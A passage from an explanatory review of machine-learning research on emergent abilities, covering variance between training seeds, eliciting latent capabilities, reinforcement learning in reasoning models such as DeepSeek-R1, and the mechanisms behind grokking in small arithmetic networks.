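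They interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. Counting has a similar limit. One-layer networks, however wide, were nearly perfect at length 30, but all failed at length 60.

There is therefore still a threshold size at which a network can learn the task at all, though most runs at that size fail. According to the plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the switch "isn't really sudden at all". That describes the odds of success, which rise gradually, but the cluster of successful runs appears abruptly.

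The evidence for a strict minimum size is also incomplete. If 200 runs all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 1.5 percent, so success below the apparent minimum may be rare rather than impossible. The steps in size are large in relative terms too, since going from two layers to three increases depth by 50 percent and going from one head to two doubles the number of heads.

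### Whether the metric creates the clusters

All-or-nothing grading can turn small differences between models into large ones, and it might do the same to differences between seeds. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with continuous measures. For each test answer they found the token to which the network gave the lowest probability, and then averaged over the test set:

score = average over answers of min*ᵢ* *P*(token *i* | earlier tokens)

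The researchers also calculated an error score from the highest loss on any token in each answer, because a failed answer usually contains few errors, which an average over all its tokens would hide. The addition runs still formed two clusters on both measures. For counting, the failed runs were more spread out. About a quarter of the two-layer runs failed, and their losses formed a broad bump in the tail of the distribution.

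The clusters therefore don't come only from all-or-nothing grading. A continuous measure such as probability can still exaggerate them, because it is limited to values between 0 and 1, and runs that differ widely on some underlying quantity can all score close to the same limit. Loss has no upper limit, so failed runs can't collect at a maximum. The second peak in the addition losses is therefore better evidence of real clusters than the one in the probabilities.

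### The experiment on MMLU

Pretraining a language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from a finished one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. They randomized the weights in its last attention layer and in its output head, which converts internal activity into token probabilities. Then they trained the whole model on a mixture of English news and practice questions for the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

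With 20 runs per mixture, nearly all models scored close to zero when practice questions made up 5 percent of the data. At 10 percent, the runs split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. When practice questions made up more than 20 percent of the data, every model scored above 25 percent.

For the revised paper, Zhao and colleagues repeated the 10 percent experiment with 80 different random replacements and applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. The result was *p* < 0.001, which means that if the true distribution had only one peak, a departure at least this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

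The two clusters are real, but they show little about how well the models know the exam subjects. A model that always answered "A" would score about 25 percent without any such knowledge. A score near zero means that the model isn't replying with a valid option, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cluster to this failure. Some runs in the high cluster did no better than guessing, so they had learned the answer format but perhaps none of the exam material.

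The runs were also far from independent, because all 80 inherited the lower layers of a single model, which had scored 39.5 percent on MMLU before its top layer was replaced. They show how chance affects the recovery of an ability that one pretraining run had already produced. Zhao and colleagues asked for future work to test whether 80 separate pretraining runs would split in the same way.

The effect of model size is less certain. At the 10 percent mixture, all 20 runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights beat guessing, but in the first version of the paper those models made five passes through the data and the smaller ones only two. In an earlier version, Zhao and colleagues also reported that the larger model showed a fairly continuous improvement as practice questions were added, without clear clusters, but in the revision they report two peaks.

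For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each, changing only the starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9 percent on MMLU, with a standard deviation between seeds of 0.5 points, which is not much more than guessing alone would produce. When the models chose between the full texts of the answers instead of the letters, they averaged 37.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

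The other benchmarks for which Madaan and colleagues gave final spreads don't show a split either. If one run in ten differed from the rest, that run alone would produce a standard deviation of about a third of the difference. The largest standard deviation was 2 points, so no run can have differed from the others by more than about 7 points.

These results don't rule out clusters on MMLU, because no run's score on the standard format had begun to rise. Madaan and colleagues also trained a single model with 13 billion weights for longer, and its score jumped at about 800 billion tokens. Someone would have to train several such models past that point to find out whether seeds separate there.

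### Fifty Pythia runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. The runs differed in their starting weights and in how the training text was shuffled and divided into batches, but most agreed closely. At every size, scores began to improve at around step 1,000 of 143,000. By about step 10,000, simple classifiers could read nearly as much linguistic information from the models' internal activity as at the end of training.

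Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both with 410 million weights. Their loss spiked during training and their scores dropped suddenly. They lost some of what they had learned, whereas the failed runs in the counting and addition experiments never learned to handle longer problems. Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that sorted checkpoints into five states by properties of their weights. The two runs took an unusual path through these states long before their scores fell.

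The small number of outliers is weaker evidence against clusters than it seems. A run counted as an outlier if its final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. If five runs out of ten scored 0.90 and five scored 0.05, each would be about one standard deviation from the mean, so none would be flagged. The plots of accuracy during training are more informative because they show the middle half of the runs close together. This rules out an even split, but one or two runs in ten could still have failed. On four of the eight tasks, models of every size performed no better than chance, so those tasks couldn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

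Models with similar scores also gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's κ of around 0.5, where 1 means that two models always choose the same answer and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. These probabilities grew further apart between steps 256 and 2,000, although each model's loss was still falling. The larger models later became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the differences between models, so their results cannot show whether the models formed two tight groups or were generally scattered.

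The contrast with Zhao and colleagues' results comes partly from the choice of task. They chose two tasks that require a network to generalize to longer inputs, knowing that results on these tasks varied widely between seeds. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided tests of this kind when comparing network designs because the results depend so much on the seed and the order of training. Hundreds of runs on counting and addition show that clusters can produce a jump, but they don't show what share of the jumps on ordinary benchmarks arose this way.

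Averaging over tasks also hides differences between runs. If a benchmark covered 20 skills equally and one run scored 0.05 instead of 0.90 on a single skill, its average would be only about 4 points lower. Allen-Zhu reports swings of 2 to 4 points between runs of models with 1.3 billion weights, which could come from failures like this or from many small differences. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent for three seeds at 3 billion weights, while their scores on a separate grammar test varied by 1.6 points. The smaller models that never learned to continue a repeated string in Baherwani and colleagues' tests were among the fifty Pythia runs. In the other runs, the timing of this learning varied randomly between seeds.

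### What separates successful runs from failed ones

If the runs still form two clusters under a continuous measure, they differ in some discrete way despite having the same design and the same kind of training data. The scores alone don't show what that difference is, but a well-designed test sometimes can.

Zhao and colleagues included such a test in their revision. Networks learned to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The training examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that follows either rule gets nearly everything right on sentences where the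 rules agree. On sentences where they differ, it scores close to 0 percent if it follows the first rule and close to 100 percent if it follows the second. The low-scoring networks have therefore also learned a rule, though the wrong one. The test doesn't show which parts of the network carry out either rule.

For counting and addition, the difference is harder to identify. A failed network might rely on a shortcut that works only at the lengths it trained on, or it might have learned most of the right procedure but get one step wrong.

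Some failed runs may only have been slow. If the moment of acquisition varies from run to run, as it does for single skills in the Pythia models, then stopping every run at the same step can end some of them before they jump. Suppose the jumps are spread evenly between steps 50,000 and 150,000 and training ends at step 100,000. Half of the runs will score high and half low, even though they differ only in when they jump. Final scores can't distinguish a late run from one that would never have succeeded, but training the failed runs for longer could.

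## Tests for an ability that is present before it shows

A model that scores low during training may already have the ability without showing it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bilingual person who normally speaks one language and uses the other only when the situation demands it.

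Developmental psychologists have long argued about when children acquire an ability, because a child can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, though they can't yet say the word, so a test that required speech would date their word knowledge too late. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to AI. They point out that removing a task demand is different from making the tested skill easier to perform. Smaller numbers make the arithmetic in a test easier, whereas replacing word problems with bare sums removes a demand and leaves the arithmetic as hard as before.

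If a model's accuracy jumps at step 8,000 of training, but a different prompt gets correct answers from the checkpoint at step 6,000, the ability must have existed by step 6,000. Researchers call drawing out an existing ability in this way elicitation. The jump marks when the ability began to show under the usual prompt. The model may still have learned something at step 8,000, such as how to respond to that prompt. The ability itself may have arrived gradually or suddenly before step 6,000.

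If the different prompt also fails, the test shows much less, because another prompt might have worked. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with 7 billion weights, the questions from five mathematics benchmarks and changed only the text around them. The model averaged 38.2 percent on the bare questions and 23.8 percent when four solved examples came first. It averaged 0.0 percent when the question was placed in a template describing a conversation with an assistant who reasons before answering, so a tester who used only that template would have concluded that the model couldn't do mathematics.

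### Smaller models and more demanding tests

Hu and Frank tested whether task demands hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones. They made two comparisons, using 13 models from five families that ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters and had not been fine-tuned.

In the first comparison, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the correct answer more probability than the listed alternatives. The tasks were number patterns and trick questions, such as what a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. (The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50.) In the second comparison, Hu and Frank either read the model's probabilities directly or asked it which word was likely to come next or which of two sentences was more grammatical.

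The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. The interaction between model size and method was statistically significant on every task except the trick questions. In the Pythia family, however, the advantage stayed about the same at all sizes on several tasks. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on number patterns and word prediction. On both tasks, the less demanding method gave better results earlier in training.

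Part of this pattern could arise without any hidden ability. For three of the four tasks, Hu and Frank measured the advantage as a difference in log odds, which are log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) for an accuracy *a*. A model that knows nothing will score about 50 percent when it chooses between two answers and close to zero when it writes its own. If its written accuracy is 1 percent, the difference in log odds is 4.6. For a capable model that scores 90 percent on choices and 80 percent on written answers, the difference is only 0.8. The gap is larger for the weak model even though it has no hidden ability.

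The grammar task avoids this problem, because guessing gives 50 percent with either method. The Pythia and OLMo models scored barely above 50 percent when asked which sentence was grammatical, while comparing the probabilities of the two sentences generally gave higher scores. On the trick questions, however, having small models choose between the correct answer and the tempting one could make them look better than they were, because they slightly preferred the correct answer but much preferred odd answers that were neither.

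### Abilities that depend on examples in the prompt

Most of the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected came from few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Lu and colleagues (2023) tested how much ability remained without these examples, using 22 tasks and models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that depends on memory (Hindu Knowledge) and one that depends on the formal rules of language (Nonsense Word Grammar). Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent reasoning abilities depend on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If so, jumps on many benchmarks might reflect the acquisition of this single ability.

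But examples may teach the model a task it could not do, or they may only make clear which familiar task the tester wants. In the second case, the model already has the ability, and its poor scores without examples reflect a failure to elicit it. The experiment as reported doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

According to the survey, the findings probably no longer matter, since later models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 perform far better. But those models had a lot of extra training, so we can't infer from their scores what GPT-3 could do without examples.

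### An image generator with a hidden ability

Park and colleagues looked for a hidden ability inside small image generators. They trained the networks on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the networks had never seen. To succeed, a network has to treat size and colour as separate properties and recombine them.

With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on the same checkpoints. One added the component for "blue" to the numbers inside the network that represent the request. The other exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance from 60 to 70 percent blue. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

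Adding "blue" from outside failed at earlier checkpoints, so the intervention alone cannot explain the success at step 6,000. The network must have learned something by then that made it work. Park and colleagues also took the module that processes the prompt from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier checkpoints of that run. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same step as the other methods had. During the remaining 2,000 steps, the network seems mainly to have learned to connect the prompt with an ability it already had.

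Some seeds succeeded and others failed when tested with ordinary prompts, but the other two methods indicated that all five had acquired the ability at nearly the same step. Some failed runs in experiments with many seeds might also have a hidden ability that final scores would not reveal.

In a test with photographs of faces, ordinary prompts never produced women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training data, even after 2 million training steps. Interventions produced them from about step 500,000. But most of the evidence comes from simple artificial pictures. The ability also appeared suddenly under the interventions, so the evidence doesn't support the view that hidden abilities grow gradually.

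### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1

In 2025 the question of hidden abilities became central to a dispute about reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely.

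DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained in this way directly from a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. In the middle of one solution, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI takes this as a sign that the model learned different forms of reflection at specific stages.

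At almost the same time, at step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. The paper attributes the jumps in both score and response length at that step to this change. The jump in the score therefore had an external cause, which may also partly explain the spikes in "wait", since longer responses leave more room for the model to reconsider.

Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero started. V3-Base already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and sometimes proposed to check its own work, as did nearly all the base models they tested. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

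To trace where the word "wait" comes from, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs whose base models hardly ever wrote it. Median accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. In one model with 32 billion weights, accuracy rose from 10.8 to 91.4 percent while "wait" appeared 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. In OLMo-3, the word became common during a late phase of pretraining that included examples of written-out reasoning, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

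Counting how often a model writes "wait" can't show whether it is good at finding its own mistakes, so Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into partial solutions and recorded how often OLMo-3 wrote the word within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47 percent of the solutions with an error and 20 percent of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 74 and 25 percent. The base model already reacted to errors, and training made it react more often and somewhat more selectively.

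### Repeated sampling

A rare ability is easy to miss if each problem gets one attempt. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts, called pass@*k*, is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A success rate of 1 percent becomes about 92 percent over 256 attempts. Since *p* is unknown, researchers make *n* attempts, count the number *c* that succeed, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* of them would include a success. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives the usual estimator:

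1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If 1 attempt in 256 succeeds, the estimate for 128 attempts is 50 percent, because half of all such selections contain the successful one. Putting *p* = 1/256 into the simple formula would give only 39 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

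Such a crossing occurs when training makes a model reliable on some problems and worse on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time, and training raises one rate to 100 percent and lowers the other to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 2 to 50 percent, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99 to 50 percent.

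Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more likely and did not add new ones. But the base model's correct answers could have been lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. To check, they read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it had answered correctly. On AIME it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case. Results were similar in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests.

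Repeated sampling can also detect a new ability when a model has gained one. A model fine-tuned on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 still solved clearly more problems than its base model when both were given many attempts.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that all the trained model's solutions already exist in the base model. It comes partly from a test of how much probability the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions, and that test used only two AIME problems. Yue and colleagues also left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

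Researchers must also decide how many attempts to count, because with enough of them even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts has some of what the task requires, but it is of little use to anyone who cannot recognize the right answer. Making it succeed every time is a lasting change in what it can do, even if it could already produce every step of the solution.

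### Skills the starting model did not show

Several replies looked for tasks that the starting model could not solve even in a large number of attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of artificial programming problems that met this condition. During reinforcement learning, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly until accuracy was almost perfect. Despite the paper's title, this resembles abrupt learning more than grokking, because performance on the training problems was itself flat before the jump.

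A model can fail many times in testing and still have a success rate above zero, and reinforcement learning gives it far more attempts than a tester does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 512 responses per training step, so a success that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear about every 20 steps. The starting models may therefore have had a tiny chance of success for training to build on. The improvement was still far too large to count as better use of an ability that ordinary sampling could have found.

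Other experiments taught models the parts of a skill but not how to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who first taught models separate functions such as *f* and *g* but never the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination and apply it in new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning could produce new combinations if the model had first learned the individual skills.

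*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result for chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five problems when the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. It brought no improvement when the fine-tuning had included only single problems, even though the model could solve each part of the chain. This may be because a model that never completes a chain never earns the reward for completing one. The models in Yuan's experiments may have started with enough occasional successes to learn from.

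What the model practises during reinforcement learning also matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on individual mathematical skills became good at them, often scoring above 69 percent, but in almost all cases could not combine them. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single operations helped little or not at all on tasks that switch between operations, while training on mixed sequences clearly helped.

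An overall success rate may not show whether a model has learned to combine skills in new ways or just executes familiar combinations better. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than before and used tree shapes they had not seen. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, an order that the overall success rate did not show.

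These findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, who used benchmarks on which the base models already had some success. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability. If a model failed to combine two functions at every number of attempts tested, but does so reliably after training, it has acquired something, even though it could already perform each function separately.

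### When the test teaches the ability

Brief fine-tuning is a common way to elicit an ability that prompts fail to bring out. But it may teach the ability rather than reveal it, in which case researchers would date its acquisition too early.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly acts on abilities and knowledge a model already has. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" that hid them. Further fine-tuning on a related task revived a hidden ability within a few steps. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned language models to match medical terms with their code numbers. The models learned a pair sooner if they already had some latent knowledge of it.

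Fast learning is therefore only weak evidence that an ability was already present. Kou and colleagues took a model that hardly ever wrote "wait" and fine-tuned it on 64 solutions in which sentences began with the word. The model then wrote "wait" 1.6 times per 1,000 tokens. The experiment shows that very little data can add something new, though a verbal habit is easier to teach than mathematics. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to help distinguish teaching a new ability from eliciting an existing one.

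To check whether a model already knows arbitrary facts, such as the code numbers of medical terms, a tester can fine-tune it on some of the codes and test it on others. If the codes follow no pattern, the fine-tuning examples can't supply the ones left out, so correct answers must come from earlier training.

Skills are harder to test because a model can generalize from the fine-tuning examples. A tester can give the same fine-tuning to a comparison model that should lack the skill, such as a much earlier checkpoint. If both reach the same score, the fine-tuning probably taught the skill. If only the later checkpoint succeeds, it had something the earlier one lacked, though this may have been a readiness to learn the skill quickly. Some forecasting methods use this readiness.

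The tester can fine-tune another copy of the model on correctly formatted but randomly chosen answers to find out whether the original lacked only the answer format, as seems to have been the case in the MMLU runs that scored near zero. A tester who tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the best one should test it again on fresh questions, since it may have done well by luck.

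## Delayed generalization in small networks that have been reverse-engineered

Better prompts and interventions can show that a model had an ability before its score rose, but they don't show how the ability works. For some very small networks that learn arithmetic, researchers have worked out the procedure the network uses. They can then use earlier checkpoints to trace how that procedure developed while the test score was still flat.

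Power and colleagues, who first reported grokking, presented each task as a table with blanks. The table for division modulo 97 had 9,312 equations (97 possible numerators times 96 possible denominators), half of them left blank. The network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

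The thousandfold delay in that run was an extreme case. To emphasize how late generalization can begin, Power and colleagues let the run continue ten times as long as most of their others and switched off weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Long delays were typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, accuracy on training and unseen equations tended to rise together. On one task, combining permutations of five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one more percent lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent.

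In the division run, the loss on unseen equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and only then fell. Loss is a finer metric than accuracy because it reflects even small gains in probability, yet it showed the network's outputs getting worse over that period rather than steadily improving. In a network that had learned modular addition, the output weights for the different numbers lay roughly in a circle, which gave a hint of what such networks learn.

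### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained the circle in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. The network soon fitted the training pairs. After around 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

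The network represents each number as an angle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs using the school identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer *c* the score

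cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

For example, each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 7 becomes 210 degrees. The identities give a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for their sum, which corresponds to 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. The candidate 4 scores (−0.5)² + 0.87², which is 1 before rounding. Its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, which is opposite 4 on the clock, scores −1.

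With 113 positions on the circle, neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart at *k* = 1, where the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number about −2, because the five waves all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

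Several checks support this explanation. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's output scores with a sum of five cosines, fitting only five numbers. This cut the loss on unseen pairs to about a fifth, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula therefore captured what made the network accurate and left out some noise.

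### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could return to earlier checkpoints and measure how much of the procedure the network already contained. They used two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the test score is flat.

The restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies. When it falls on unseen pairs, the rotation procedure has begun to work, even if other parts of the network still outweigh it. Researchers compute the excluded loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low as long as memorized answers are enough to fit those pairs, and rises as the network comes to depend on the rotation procedure.

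These measures divide the run into three phases. During memorization, the network fits the training pairs without the rotation procedure. During circuit formation, the procedure develops and the restricted loss falls, but test accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changes. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumps during this last phase, after the circuit has formed, so using it to date the learning would give too late a time.

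A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that on an unseen pair the rotation circuit adds *g* to the score of the correct answer, while the memorized material adds *m* to the score of some wrong answer. The network answers correctly only if *g* is larger than *m*. The circuit can therefore grow to 90 percent of the strength it needs without producing any more correct answers, and a small further change then makes the answer correct. If *g* and *m* each vary little from pair to pair, most of the answers will become correct at about the same time.

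Nanda and colleagues could compute these measures only after analysing the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically build progress measures this way, deriving them from a finished mechanism and then applying them to earlier stages of training. Researchers can avoid this if they know the correct rule beforehand. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a task whose answers form a checkerboard on a 48-by-48 grid, so the part of the output that follows the rule can be separated directly.

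### Two circuits in competition

A network that already answers every training question correctly seems to have no reason to change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that the new method is cheaper. With weight decay, training in effect minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + *α* × ½ × (weight norm)²

where the weight norm measures the overall size of the weights and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Larger weights allow more confident predictions, which lower the first term but raise the second. A circuit is efficient if it achieves high confidence with small weights. Suppose that a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 10 to reach a certain confidence, and a generalizing circuit needs only 5. Their penalties are 50*α* and 12.5*α*. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by shifting from one to the other, even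 though accuracy on the training data is already perfect.

Generalization is delayed only if the generalizing circuit also takes longer to learn. To check that these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues replaced the two circuits with fixed lookup tables and let training adjust only the strength of each. When the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, test loss fell after the usual delay. When the generalizing table was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened at the same rate, the delay disappeared.

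Their theory also explains the effect of dataset size. Each additional training example is one more thing to memorize, so memorization becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, whereas a general rule already covers the new example. At some critical size the two circuits should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived two new predictions from this:

- If a network that has already grokked continues training on a dataset well below the critical size, it should return to memorizing and lose its ability to generalize ("ungrokking").
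- If a network trains on a dataset near the critical size, it may show a delayed rise to a mediocre score ("semi-grokking").

Varma and colleagues observed both of the behaviours they had predicted, ungrokking and semi-grokking. In one semi-grokking run, test accuracy reached 83 percent. Nobody had reported either behaviour before, so these results are stronger evidence for the theory than a fit to curves they had already seen. They acknowledge that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

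The role of weight decay is less certain. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularization, a general term for pressure towards simpler solutions. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that networks learning addition modulo 97 grokked only within a narrow range of weight decay. But Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking without it on modular addition and subtraction, while the weight norm rose continuously.

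Different stopping times could explain part of the disagreement. The division run needed almost a million steps, and anyone who stopped it at 100,000 would have concluded that the network doesn't grok without weight decay. Some of the counterevidence also concerns whether a network generalizes at all, rather than whether it does so after a delay. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes a network that learned modular addition without weight decay from 80 percent of the table. This shows that generalization doesn't require weight decay, but with so much data there may have been little delay.

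Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, reviews several other accounts of grokking that don't rely on weight decay. In one, by Kumar and colleagues (2024), a network first fits its training data using features close to its random starting ones, and generalizes only once training has changed those features enough. Leon suggests that some of the accounts may describe the same process at different levels. The efficiency theory is well supported where weight decay is present, but it can't fully explain grokking in every network.

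### Different algorithms with the same score

A perfect test score doesn't show which algorithm a network learned. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) cites Zhong and colleagues (2023), who showed that networks can learn different algorithms in different training runs on the same task. For modular addition, researchers call two of these algorithms the clock and the pizza.

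The clock is the rotation procedure described above. The pizza starts from the midpoint between the two input points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint depends on *a* + *b*, so it carries information about the answer. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is close to 1 if the two points are near each other and close to 0 if they are on opposite sides. At any one frequency, the pizza therefore gives a weak signal for some pairs, and other frequencies have to make up for it. The clock's signal doesn't depend on *a* − *b*. If two networks both get every sum right, the way their confidence varies from pair to pair can still distinguish them.

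Networks that use the same general method can rely on different numbers of frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules on addition modulo 31. To retain 95 percent of its accuracy, a network needed an average of 6.7 frequencies with standard training and 9.3 with an alternative rule called DFC. Removing the same few frequencies would therefore damage one network more than the other.

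The same features can develop without a delay. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), networks that grokked modular addition and networks that learned it steadily both ended up with waves of particular frequencies in their weights, concentrated to a similar degree. So finding these features in a finished network doesn't show that its score ever jumped, even when they are known to underlie the ability.

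### The state of the network at the jump

To describe what a network learned during a jump, a researcher might examine the checkpoint at which test accuracy rises. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested whether one common measurement has settled by then. The measurement, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions a weight matrix really uses. If direction *i* has strength *σ*ᵢ, its share of the total is *p*ᵢ = *σ*ᵢ² / Σ*σ*ⱼ², and

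effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90 percent of the total and the other 10 percent, the effective rank is about 1.4.

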